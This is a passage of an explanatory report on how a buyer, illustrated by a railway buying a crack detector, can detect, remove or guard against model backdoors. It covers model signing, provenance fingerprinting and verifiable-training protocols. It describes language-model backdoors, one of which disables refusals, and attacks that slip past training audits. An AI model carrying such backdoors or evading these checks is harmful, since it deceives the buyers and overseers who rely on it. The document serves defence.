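*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a buyer could remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, comparing this to washing your hands without first checking for germs. This approach comes from older work on programs that correct their own errors.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and someone has made it give the wrong answer to 20 + 30. To find 20 + 30, the user picks a random number, say 7, and asks for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7. The program returns 27 and 23, and the user then asks for 27 + 23 and gets 50. This is correct because the random number cancels out and the program was never asked for 20 + 30.

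This also works if the program makes many errors. If 15% of its answers are wrong, scattered at random, all three steps are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats the process 101 times with new random numbers, the majority answer is right about 99% of the time.

Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to models that are accurate on average but may give bad answers to inputs chosen by an attacker. The buyer sends the model random inputs that each look ordinary, instead of the suspicious input. If the model answers these correctly, the buyer can combine the answers to get the one for the original input. The buyer only needs to query the model, so in principle a customer of a hosted service could do this too.

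The answers can be combined only if the task has a suitable structure. The proofs require the true answers to be close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function (one of a class of yes-or-no rules that includes shallow decision trees). They also assume that the attacker doesn't control the true answers. They show that the cleaned answers are accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor, but they don't guarantee that every cleaned answer is correct.

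The track-defect detector almost certainly falls outside these assumptions. Nobody knows a simple polynomial that turns a million pixel values into "cracked" or "sound", and adding two photographs of track doesn't produce another photograph of track. A model that predicted rail wear from tonnage and speed might qualify. But the railway could perhaps fit such a model itself, and Goldwasser and colleagues accept that their method is useful only if it takes fewer resources than learning from scratch.

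Adding random noise to each input is a more general defence. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors found that it works only if the defender knows roughly how much a trigger changes the input. A dab of paint changes many pixels, so noise strong enough to hide it would probably hide thin cracks too.

Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which standard safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models, and training on adversarial examples made them harder to detect. More specialised training has done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that improved removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues add new backdoors to a suspect model, which causes the unknown backdoor and the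 new ones to cluster in the model's internal representations. Further training then restores harmless answers when any of them is triggered. Neither method comes with a proof that no backdoor remains.

Deleting parts of a model can weaken a backdoor, but it can also damage the model's general ability. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, components that relate different parts of a text, from models with a backdoor that switched off refusals. The backdoor's success rate fell from about 21% to 10%, and the models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. With a backdoor that made answers negative, removing parts damaged general ability about as much as it weakened the backdoor. At the most extreme setting, general ability fell to the level of guessing and the backdoor worked more often than before.

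A buyer who finds the part of a model that responds to a trigger may still be unable to remove the hidden behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly, yet switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. A buyer could still reject any input that activates such features. The railway would then send an inspector to the stretch of track shown in each rejected image.

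Reese and colleagues regard completely removing a backdoor as an unsolved problem. If the railway had good evidence that the detector contained one, refusing the detector would be safer than repairing it.

### What a clean scan is worth

A clean scan should lower the buyer's estimate of the risk, by an amount that depends on which backdoors the scanner can find. Suppose 1 in 100 models from similar suppliers has a backdoor, a figure invented for this example. If a scanner finds 36 of every 41, as Microsoft's did in its larger test, a clean result lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.12%. If half of all backdoors are of a kind the scanner never finds, the risk falls only to about 0.56%. If the developer has studied the scanner and chosen a backdoor it can't detect, the risk stays at 1%. A clean scan is therefore better evidence against backdoors from poisoned public data than against those planted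 by a skilled developer who knows which scanner the buyer uses.

Alarms can also be wrong. If the same 1% of models are backdoored and the scanner has the same detection rate but also flags 2% of clean models, only about three in ten alarms would be real. A scanner that names a likely trigger is much more useful here than one that gives only an anomaly score, because the buyer can test the trigger by adding it to some ordinary inputs.

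A clean scan shouldn't change the railway's estimate of the miss rate, and it doesn't show where the training images came from or whether the developer kept to the contract. It applies only to the scanned file, so the railway has to scan every update and make sure that the trains are running the file it scanned.

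## How can a buyer confirm who made a model and that it has not been changed?

The railway can compute the file's hash when it scans the file and have each train compute it again before loading the detector. If the hashes match, the file has not changed since the scan. The railway also needs the developer's signature to find out whether the developer released that file.

### Signing a whole model

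A model usually arrives as a folder of files, which for the detector might include the weights, a description of the architecture and a settings file with the alarm threshold. If the developer signed each file separately, an attacker could combine the new weights with an old settings file. Both signatures would be valid, but the old threshold might be too high for the new weights, causing the detector to miss cracks.

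Signing the folder as a unit prevents this. The main format for doing so is OpenSSF Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, and CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, explains how to use it:

1. The developer computes a hash of every file.
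2. The developer lists the files and their hashes in a manifest, using a standard layout so that the same folder always produces the same manifest.
3. The developer signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file, which leaves the model itself untouched.
4. The buyer checks the signature with the developer's public key.
5. The buyer recomputes the hash of every file and compares it with the manifest. One mismatch is enough to fail the check.

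The buyer should also reject any file that the manifest doesn't list, since an attacker could otherwise add a program to the folder without changing the signed files.

Very large models take a while to hash. One version of Llama 3.1 is 131 gigabytes, which would take a little over two minutes at an assumed speed of one gigabyte per second. *Sentry* (2025) focuses on this step, and CoSAI suggests hashing several files, or several parts of one file, at the same time.

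CoSAI wants developers to sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. It wants buyers to verify the signature just before they load the model, which the railway would do on the train. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) proposes a check of this kind for servers. In its strict mode, the model doesn't start if the signature is wrong or missing, or if the checking program crashes. A missing signature has to count as a failure because anyone who can replace the stored model can also delete the signature next to it. With a check this strict, the detector would stay off on some journeys, and inspectors would have to inspect the line instead.

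The signature on an old version remains valid, so an attacker could also deliver last year's detector, with its known faults. The railway therefore has to know which version it should receive.

### Signing with a login

Ordinary signatures leave the developer with a secret key to guard for years, and the buyer has to find out somehow that the public key really is the developer's. Sigstore, a free signing service, replaces the long-lived key with a login. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how this works for models:

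1. The developer, or its automated training system, logs in through an identity provider, such as the company that runs its email accounts.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new public key to that identity. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
3. The developer's software signs the manifest.
4. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log and returns a proof that the entry is there.
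5. The buyer checks the signature, the certificate and the proof, and compares the identity in the certificate with the one it expects.

The log is a tree of hashes, in which each hash covers the two below it. Sigstore can prove that an entry is in a log of a billion entries by supplying only about 30 hashes, since 2^30 is roughly a billion. The buyer can still check the signature years after the certificate expires.

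The comparison in the last step is easy to neglect, but the other steps are nearly useless without it, because anybody can sign a model under their own name. Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's working group on AI, gives an example in OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026). Several accounts on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, offer Llama models. One belongs to Meta, which makes Llama, and others belong to security researchers who want to show that a familiar name is not enough. All of them could produce valid signatures. The railway should therefore write the expected identity and identity provider into its contract, and ignore any identity or provider details that arrive with the file.

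The log also doesn't record how a file reached the buyer. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that a file uploaded to two download sites carries the same signature on both. This matters little if the railway has checked the hashes and the version, but it could matter after an incident, when investigators want to know which site supplied an obsolete copy.

### When someone steals a key or an account

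A thief who copies a developer's long-lived signing key can sign models in the developer's name until somebody notices and tells buyers to stop accepting the key. The thief can sign them on a private computer, leaving no trace.

Sigstore leaves no such key to steal, but a thief can take over the developer's login account, get genuine certificates and pass all the buyer's checks. Sigstore's advantage is that the forged signature appears in a public log, where the developer can see it. The log only exposes the signature, and only to someone who looks, so Sigstore is too optimistic when it describes the log as a way to stop a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them. If the developer looks every Monday, a detector that a thief signs on Tuesday could run for six days before anyone notices.

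Recovering the account doesn't invalidate the forged signature, so the buyer has to refuse that particular file by its hash. The railway could protect itself with fairly little effort by waiting a week before it installs a release, and by phoning someone it knows at the developer to confirm the hash.

### Three kinds of claim

A developer can sign more than a list of files. CoSAI divides signed claims about models, known as attestations, into three kinds:

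| Kind of claim | What the signer asserts | Railway example |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | This model has this hash | The developer signs the hash of release 3 of the detector |
| Provenance | Someone made this model by this process from these inputs | The developer signs a statement that it trained release 3 on the railway's own images, starting from a named base model |
| Property | This model has this property | A test laboratory signs a statement that release 3 missed 4 of 9,150 cracked rails |

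In CoSAI's scheme, the buyer decides whether it trusts the signer, then checks the signature, and only then considers the claim. The right signer depends on the claim. Only the developer can say much about how the model was trained, but it benefits from reporting a low miss rate, so the railway would rather get that figure from a laboratory it chose itself.

A provenance claim is harder to fake if the developer's training system signs it during the training run than if a manager signs it a month later, although an insider who controls the training system can falsify either one.

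A model with a long history could need dozens of attestations, each in its own file. OpenSSF is working on a format that would hold them together. One proposal gives each claim its own line, but Maruseac warns that somebody could delete a line. A supplier could, for example, remove a failed test and leave the passes. The railway can partly guard against this by deciding in advance which claims its acceptance policy requires.

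Proposals to link claims about each stage of a model's life, from training data to outputs, are still drafts. One draft before the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, proposes recording hashes of the original weights, the compressed weights and the compression program. It is an individual submission, so the railway can't yet expect suppliers to follow it.

### Bills of materials

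A bill of materials for AI lists a model's components, such as its base model, data sets, software and licences, in a form that programs can read. If researchers find a fault in a base model, the railway can search its bills to see which of its models are affected. A bill needs a signature to serve as a kind of provenance claim, because anybody could have written an unsigned one.

An AI bill of materials is only as useful as the information used to make it. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated bills for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, using a tool that collects what the publishers have posted. Every bill had the required structure, but fields such as those for limitations and responsible use were often empty. A buyer who checked only that a bill existed and had the right format would have accepted all of them.

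*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted what publishers declare for 1.92 million Hugging Face models. Publishers named a base model for only 29.6% of them and listed the training data sets for 7.1%. Some of the models with no named base were presumably trained from scratch. Only 7.7% of all the models had received a "like", so many are probably unused experiments, and the models a business would consider may be better documented.

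Buyers often don't keep track either. In November 2026, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already widely use Chinese models with downloadable weights, but that much of this use is hard to track.

### Who signs models today

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The customer downloads the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and runs a free program that checks them.

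NVIDIA signs models just before publication, so its signature gives no protection against earlier tampering. For example, the signature on its copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 shows that NVIDIA released that copy, but the customer has to trust that NVIDIA got the right files from Meta. NVIDIA tells customers to download the certificate from the catalogue service. A careful buyer would compare it with a copy from somewhere else, because an attacker who controlled the service could replace the model, signature and certificate together.

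OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) described a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, that signs each model during upload under the uploader's Kaggle identity. By July 2026, Maruseac was describing this as how uploads to Kaggle work. The uploader doesn't have to do anything extra, which should help adoption. But the signature identifies only the uploader, so someone who downloads another company's model and uploads it again also gets a valid signature in their own name.

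It is hard to say how common signing has become. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured it on Hugging Face before the OpenSSF format existed. In July 2026, OpenSSF named NVIDIA and Kaggle as adopters but did not say how many models had been signed. Wider support on model-sharing sites was still to come, as was support in PyTorch, software that many developers use to train and run models.

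Even when a developer signs its model, people often run a different file. Many users of language models download a compressed copy that someone else made by rounding the weights. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of such copies on Hugging Face to see whether an outsider could repeat the compression and get exactly the same file. None of the 198 recorded enough information for this, because none described the computer environment that produced the copy.

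That environment can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and computes 1.1 × 1.3 + 0.03. If it rounds after multiplying, it gets 1.4 + 0.03 = 1.43, which rounds to 1.4. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 1.46, which rounds to 1.5. Some processors do the first by default and others the second, so two honest people can produce different files.

The problem looks fixable. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four well-documented collections, but the published descriptions were enough for only one. When they supplied the missing compiler setting and the exact precision used for each part of the model, they reproduced seven of the eight on ordinary PC processors.

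Whoever makes a compressed copy of a model can sign it, but a valid signature doesn't rule out a backdoor, because a dishonest signer could have added one. If a contractor converts the railway's detector, the railway should ask for a record of every input and setting, repeat the conversion, and compare the hashes of the two copies. It would be simpler for the railway to convert the model in the first place. Neither precaution helps if the developer has prepared the original weights so that ordinary rounding produces harmful behaviour in the compressed copy.

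### Tracing a model's ancestry

A developer may hide that it adapted someone else's model. Traces of the original often survive in the weights, and there are several ways to test for them.

The simplest test treats the weights of two models as long lists of numbers, w and v, and computes their cosine similarity:

cos(w, v) = (w · v) / (|w| |v|)

Two independently trained models should score close to zero, even if they have the same architecture. Two unrelated random lists of a million numbers typically score about 0.001 above or below zero. If v is instead an adapted copy of w, with changes one tenth as large as w and in an unrelated direction, the score is 1/√(1 + 0.1²), or about 0.995, which could hardly be a coincidence.

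A developer can defeat this test by reordering the model's internal units, which scrambles the lists without changing any answers. Cisco, the network equipment company, therefore combines several signals in its free Model Provenance Kit. One signal is how the numbers that represent different words relate to each other, which reordering the units would not change. Another comes from the small layers that keep the model's internal values in a steady range, because adapting a model barely changes them.

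Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated. The kit misclassified four pairs (3.6%). Cisco says that all four involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a model from 12 layers to 4 or rebuilding its vocabulary. The kit correctly recognised all the related pairs in which another organisation had adapted a model and released it under a new name. Buyers are most likely to encounter this kind of change, but a developer who wanted to hide a model's origin could make one of the drastic changes instead.

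False matches become a problem when the buyer has no particular ancestor in mind and has to search the kit's database of about 150 base models. Even if the kit had made no mistakes on the 56 unrelated pairs, its true rate of false matches could be as high as about 5% at 95% confidence, or seven or eight per search. The real rate is probably much lower, because Cisco deliberately picked difficult pairs. The kit also works only on transformers, so the railway could use it on the detector only if the detector is one.

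Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don't have passports*, examined the ancestry of NVIDIA's Nemotron family of models. NVIDIA built some of them on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, some on Meta's Llama, and some on its own base models. Cisco compared the weights of these and other models, while the company VAIL compared their behaviour. VAIL's method gives every model the same input and condenses the scores each model assigns to possible next words into a fingerprint. For each Nemotron model, the researchers counted how many of the most similar models in the catalogue were Qwen models.

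| Base of the Nemotron models | Average share of Qwen among similar models, by weights | The same, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| For comparison: Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the groups in the order expected from NVIDIA's documents, so adapting and renaming a model doesn't remove all signs of its ancestry. But these are group averages, which can't establish the ancestry of a single model. Measured by weights, the share of Qwen ranged from 7% to 33% both among the Qwen-based models and among those built on NVIDIA's own bases, so a buyer who saw 20% couldn't tell which group the model came from.

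NVIDIA's own models may also behave like Qwen because NVIDIA used Qwen models to generate training data. Chang and colleagues accept that their results can't distinguish this from other explanations, and they treat similarity as a reason to investigate, not as proof. Cisco advises buyers to ask vendors for evidence about base models, training data and access after release, and to use fingerprints where the answers are incomplete. If the railway's developer said it had used no base model and a test found a close match, the railway would have good grounds to demand the training records.

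### Is the hosted service running the model it names?

Customers of a hosted service don't receive the model file, so they can't check its hash. Some providers sign parts of their output, but usually for their own use. For example, Anthropic signs its models' written reasoning so that its service can recognise that reasoning when a customer sends it back. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that such signatures don't give outsiders proof of where an output came from.

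If the weights are public, customers can instead compare the service's answers with those of a reference copy. This is fairly easy with a detector, because it should give the same answer to the same image every time. The compressed detector described earlier disagreed with the original on 6 defects in 10,000. By the zero-failure formula, the railway would need to test about 5,000 defects for a 95% chance of seeing at least one disagreement. If the service returns scores as well as alarms, a few images might be enough, because compression changes almost every score slightly. The railway would first have to measure how much the scores vary between computers that run the same model.

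Language models are harder to compare because they usually choose their words partly at random, so the customer has to compare how often each answer occurs. Suppose the railway asks whether a certain inspection report is urgent, and the reference copy answers "yes" 60% of the time while a cheaper model answers "yes" 50% of the time. The railway needs about 265 answers from the service to tell them apart with a 5% risk of error in either direction. If the cheaper model answers "yes" 59% of the time, the railway needs about 26,000 answers.

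A permutation test can compare longer answers. The railway collects 500 answers from the service and 500 from the reference copy, and measures how much the two groups differ, for example in word choice. It then shuffles all 1,000 answers into two random groups and measures the difference again, repeating this step until it has done 999 shuffles. If the service runs the model it names, the original difference should be similar to those from the shuffles. If only nine shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the original, the probability of such a result by chance is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 1%.

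These tests have some awkward weaknesses:

- A provider can switch models for only some of the queries. If it sends one query in ten to the model that answers "yes" 50% of the time, the overall share falls from 60% to 59%, and the railway needs 26,000 answers again.
- The provider may recognise the test, so the railway should mix test questions with its normal queries and send them from its normal account.
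- Honest differences, such as hidden instructions that the provider adds to each query, can look like a different model.
- A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate produces two or three false alarms a year, so the railway should repeat a failed test before accusing anybody.

If the weights are secret, the buyer has no reference copy. Comparing new answers with saved ones can still reveal a change, but it can't show that the provider was running the named model in the first place.

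### Attestation by hardware

Some processors can sign a statement about the software they are running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, and the chip runs the software in a protected area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to alter. A hosted detector could use this as follows:

1. The chip hashes the serving program as it loads, and the program hashes the weights.
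2. The railway sends a random number, so that the provider can't reuse an old statement.
3. The chip signs the random number, both hashes, and the public key that the program will use for its encrypted connection.
4. The railway checks the chip's signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the hashes with those of the program and model it approved.
5. The railway sends its images over that encrypted connection, so that only the program it has just checked can read them.

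If all this works, the railway gets much better evidence than a statistical test could give, and it doesn't need to see the weights. A model that differs by one weight has a different hash, and the provider can't send some of the images to a cheaper model without the railway noticing.

However, the railway has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the protected area, which someone with physical access to the machine may be able to attack. Someone the railway trusts should also have inspected the serving program's code. The chip confirms which program is running, but the program itself hashes the weights, so a program written to deceive could hash the approved model and then run another. The provider also has to own suitable hardware and agree to use it, which a small customer can't insist on.

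Erfan and colleagues list several research systems that apply the same idea to other stages of a model's lifecycle. Atlas records a model's history using protected hardware and public logs, Laminator produces hardware-backed statements of a model's properties, and AICert ties a model to its training settings and to hashes of its data. AICert is a step towards proving that training followed an agreed procedure, which is harder than identifying a finished file.

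### What a valid signature leaves open

The detector with the yellow-paint backdoor could pass every signature check described here. Google says signing lets users trust a model if the training infrastructure is trustworthy. Maruseac mentions an intern who sabotaged a colleague's training run by altering a saved copy of the half-trained model. Training continued from the altered copy, so a signature on the final model would have been valid despite the sabotage.

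A valid signature doesn't show that a detector is well designed or that its developer's claims are true. A developer that used a base model can sign a statement that it didn't, and the signature will show only who made the statement. CoSAI's remedy is for buyers to trust a signer less if it turns out to have lied. This requires buyers to discover the lie, and it works best with developers who expect to sell more models.

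A signature can help developers show that someone else altered a model after release, but CoSAI is wrong to tell producers that signing makes them "immune to claims of negligence or liability". If developers release a faulty detector, their signature is evidence against them, because they can no longer plausibly say that the file came from somebody else. That may be one of the better reasons for the railway to insist on a signature.

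## What can a developer prove about training and performance to a buyer who does not trust it?

A signature on a developer's account of its training doesn't prove that the account is true. Alkharsh, Abadi and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *SoK* with Raspberry Pis, small computers that handed their training to a stronger machine. Authenticating the messages exposed tampering but couldn't show that the stronger machine had done the prescribed training.

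To show more, the developer has to act as a prover, who makes a claim and supplies evidence for it. The railway is the verifier, who checks the evidence with far less computing power. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats claims about training separately from claims about test results, and neither kind of proof can replace the other.

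### Replaying part of the training

During training, the developer can regularly save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the half-trained weights, and record which images it used in each step. The railway can then pick two neighbouring checkpoints, repeat the steps between them, and see whether it arrives at the second one. Researchers call this proof-of-learning. The developer has to hand over the hashes of all its checkpoints before it learns which steps the railway will repeat, because otherwise it could carry out only those steps honestly.

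If a share f of the segments is false and the railway repeats n segments at random, it catches at least one false segment with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the segments are false, 100 checks have a 63% chance of catching at least one, and 300 checks have a 95% chance. If one segment in 10,000 is false, 100 checks have only a 1% chance. In a run of exactly 10,000 segments, the railway would have to repeat 9,500 of them for a 95% chance of catching the false one.

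Spot checks therefore work better against a lazy developer, who has to skip a lot of training to save much money, than against a saboteur, who may need to change very little. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) altered 100 of the 10,000 steps in an image classifier's training for each of ten target examples. All ten attacks produced the intended wrong answer, while the classifier's accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

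The railway also has to tolerate the rounding differences described earlier. These build up over longer segments, giving a dishonest developer more room to hide changes. Su and colleagues tested a check that measures the distance between the two sets of weights. On a language model with 4 billion weights, none of their attacks passed with single-step segments, but all of them passed with segments of 2,000 steps. On the image classifier, 60% passed even with single-step segments.

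*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) notes that other researchers have also demonstrated practical attacks on proof-of-learning. It suggests that such proofs may suit only low-value tasks, which would exclude detecting cracked rails.

### Two companies and a referee

Arun and colleagues propose refereed delegation instead. The railway gives the same training job to two companies and accepts the result if both return identical weights. If the weights differ, a referee, who can be the railway itself, finds out who is wrong without repeating the training. For a run of 160,000 steps, this could work as follows:

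1. Each company sends the hashes of 20 evenly spaced checkpoints. The referee looks for the first one that differs, which narrows the dispute to 8,000 steps.
2. The companies repeat those 8,000 steps and save 20 new checkpoints. The same procedure narrows the dispute to 400 steps, then 20, then one.
3. A training step consists of many operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The companies send hashes that cover the inputs and outputs of each operation, and the referee finds the first operation on which they disagree.
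4. If the companies agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee performs that operation and sees which company is wrong.

Each company repeats about 5% of its training. The referee needs only about a hundredth of the computing resources used to run the model.

If at least one company is honest, the railway gets the correct weights. If both cheat in the same way, no dispute arises and the railway accepts a false result. It should therefore choose companies that are unlikely to collude and that don't use the same data centre.

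The method also requires two honest companies to get exactly the same weights. Ordinary processors don't guarantee this, because the order of additions affects the rounding. On a computer that keeps two significant digits, (100 + 4) + 4 comes to 100, but 100 + (4 + 4) comes to 110. Verde's software always adds in the same order. When it multiplies two tables, it can still compute many entries at once, but it adds the terms of each entry one after another.

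This slows training. For a Llama language model with 1 billion weights, training took 67% longer on a large data-centre processor and 374% longer on a smaller one. Adapting a model with 8 billion weights took 126% longer. Since two companies each do the training, the total cost in the best of these cases is about 3.3 times that of ordinary training. At that ratio, the railway's adaptation, which would cost $1,920 to run once, would cost about $6,400.

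That seems reasonable for a safety-related model, but Verde can't do the job yet. Each company can use only one processor, while the railway's example needed eight, and the software was built around a few language models. Both companies also need the training data, so the method doesn't suit a developer who wants to keep its data secret.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement about secret data without revealing anything else about that data. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the training data and the model's weights without revealing them. The developer then proves that the agreed training procedure, applied to the committed data, produces the committed weights.

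The railway can check such a proof without repeating the calculation because the developer expresses each step in polynomials. Two different polynomials agree at only a few points. For example, x² + 1 and 3x + 1 agree only at x = 0 and x = 3. If a developer falsely claims they are the same and the railway tests a random x from 101 possible values, the false claim has a 2/101 chance of passing. Real systems choose from more than 10^70 values, which makes the risk negligible. The commitment prevents the developer from changing the polynomials after seeing x.

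Some operations, such as the exponentials in language models, are hard to express as polynomials. For these, the developer proves that every pair of input and output appears in a public table. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines these techniques to cover every calculation in training LoRA adapters (small add-on files) for language models with up to 13 billion weights.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. According to Arun and colleagues, proving a computation takes at least 10,000 times as much work as running it. *zkDL* (2023) reported proving each training step in less than a second for a network with 10 million weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a later system, needed 882 seconds per step for a network of about the same size. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps would take 102 days.

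Kaizen produces a single proof of 1.63 megabytes that the railway could check in about an eighth of a second. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) explains that each step's proof also establishes that the previous step's proof was valid, so the railway needs only the last one.

Adapter training takes less computation to prove because it changes far fewer weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proving times of about 17 seconds per step for a small adapter and 31 seconds for a larger one. At those rates, a run of 10,000 steps would take between two and four days to prove, and a laptop could check the final proof in 0.18 seconds. A buyer who commissions an adapter could reasonably ask for such a proof.

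The developer can also answer later questions about its secret data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to the data and weights, proves that training on the data produced the weights, and then proves that its answers to auditors' questions are correct. The railway could ask how many training images show wet track, or whether any of its test photographs is among them. But an exact search for a test photograph would miss a different photograph of the same crack. ZkAudit is also slow. Liang and colleagues report that it takes 328 seconds per training step for a network with 3.5 million weights.

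### Replay with a deposit

OVIG, the scheme by Su and colleagues, returns to replaying checkpoints but improves the comparison and adds a financial penalty. It is meant for buyers who pay an outside company to adapt an open model:

1. The buyer publishes the base model, the data, the settings and the random seeds.
2. The developer trains the model, saves a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, say, and posts a hash that covers all the checkpoints on a blockchain, a public record that nobody can alter afterwards.
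3. A random draw then selects some of the segments, for example 5%, and each member of a committee repeats them.
4. The committee compares gradients instead of weights. A gradient is a list of numbers that shows how the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly. The committee computes one gradient at its own endpoint and another at the developer's, using the same examples.
5. If the differences exceed limits set in advance, the developer loses its payment and some or all of its deposit.

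Su and colleagues set the limits by measuring how much gradients differ between honest runs on different processors, and allowed three times that difference. OVIG rejected every segment in which the developer had taken one of four shortcuts, such as skipping a tenth of the examples. The researchers also tested OVIG against an attacker who knew the limits and stayed just inside them. This attacker never changed a targeted answer, even with 2,000-step segments, where the older distance check often failed.

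This verification requires little extra computation or storage. For a run of a million steps that trains 25 million of a model's 4 billion weights, Su and colleagues estimate that a five-member committee checking 5% of the segments adds 14.3% to the computation, excluding the one-time work of setting the limits. Saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduces the storage from about 90 terabytes to 46 gigabytes.

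Much of the security comes from the deposit, though. In that run, the committee repeats 25 of 500 segments, so a developer who falsifies one segment has a 95% chance of getting away with it. Su and colleagues calculate that a deposit of about $493 would make cheating unprofitable in their example. This may be enough to deter a developer who wants to save on computing. But suppose that a saboteur would gain $1 million from altering one segment. If honest developers fail the audit 0.5% of the time, as Su and colleagues assume, their formula requires a deposit of roughly

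(1 − 0.05) × $1,000,000 / (0.05 − 0.005) ≈ $21 million

less the developer's fee. Few honest developers could put up that much.

When Su and colleagues reused limits from one data set on another, up to 1.1% of honest segments failed. At 1.1%, an honest developer would fail an audit of 25 segments about 24% of the time, so the railway should have the limits measured on its own images. The railway also has to let the committee members see the data and trust that most of them are honest. OVIG doesn't cover attacks on the optimiser's internal records, which some training methods use to decide how far to move each weight.

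| Method | Size of model in the tests | Cost | Whom or what the buyer trusts | Data stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | 4 billion weights, 25 million of them trained | The repeated segments | The tolerance, which attackers have exploited | No |
| Refereed delegation (Verde) | 1 billion weights | At best 3.3 times ordinary training | At least one of the two companies | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof of all training (Kaizen) | 10 million weights | 882 seconds per step | The cryptography | Yes |
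| OVIG | 4 billion weights, 25 million of them trained | 14.3% more computation | Most of the committee, the limits and the deposit | No |

### A faithful run on bad data

All of these methods can confirm that a training run was faithful even if the data was bad. If the developer's data set contains the doctored yellow-paint images, honest training on it produces the backdoor. Replaying the run gives the same weights, two honest companies agree on them, and the zero-knowledge proof is valid. A backdoor already in the base model can survive in the same way. A developer who trained twenty detectors and delivered the only one that passed the tests can also truthfully prove how it trained that one.

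A railway learns much more from a proof of training if it supplied the images and labels itself. It can then rule out added images and later changes to the weights, so the main places left to look for a backdoor are its own data and the base model. If the developer keeps the data secret, the railway learns only that the developer did what it promised with images that nobody else has inspected.

### Checking labels from someone with an interest in the result

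A buyer who has the detector can measure its performance directly, but getting the correct labels may be expensive. The railway has to send an inspector to the track to find out whether a faint line in a photograph is a crack. A developer or contractor with more inspectors could supply the labels, but it might falsify them to make one detector look better.

In 2021, Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff found a way to use such labels. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, adapt the method to choosing between two models. Suppose the railway will accept a detector whose error rate exceeds the other's by at most η. It collects on the order of 1/η² unlabelled images and 1/η images that its own inspectors have labelled. It removes the inspectors' labels, mixes the two sets and sends all the images to the prover. If any of the prover's labels contradicts an inspector's,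 the railway rejects all the prover's labels. Otherwise it uses them to compare the detectors.

For η = 1%, this means about 10,000 unlabelled images and 100 labelled ones, multiplied by constants that depend on the confidence required. The number of unlabelled images grows quickly because halving the error of a statistical estimate takes four times as many examples. The railway uses the labelled images as a spot check, and 300 of them give it a 95% chance of catching a prover who gives false labels to 1% of the images.

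The prover must not be able to tell which images have hidden labels. If the railway's inspectors had visited only one line, the prover could label images from that line honestly and lie about the others. The number of images the prover has to label also becomes prohibitive when the permitted error η is small, reaching about a million for η = 0.1%.

### Two competing provers

Canetti and colleagues can reduce the railway's own inspections to one by using two competing provers. As in Verde, at least one prover has to be honest. In the railway's case, the provers could be two rival developers, each trying to sell its own detector.

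In the formal definition, L(h) is the error rate of a model h, and the buyer chooses between h₀ and h₁. Whatever the dishonest prover does, the following must hold with probability at least 1 − β:

L(chosen model) ≤ α × min(L(h₀), L(h₁)) + η

With α = 1 and η = 0.01, the chosen detector's error rate is at most one percentage point above the better detector's. With α = 1.1 and η = 0, it is at most 1.1 times the better detector's, so if the better detector makes 10 errors in 10,000 images, the chosen one makes at most 11.

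The simplest protocol uses α = 1:

1. The railway sends the same random images, on the order of 1/η² of them, to both provers.
2. Both provers label every image.
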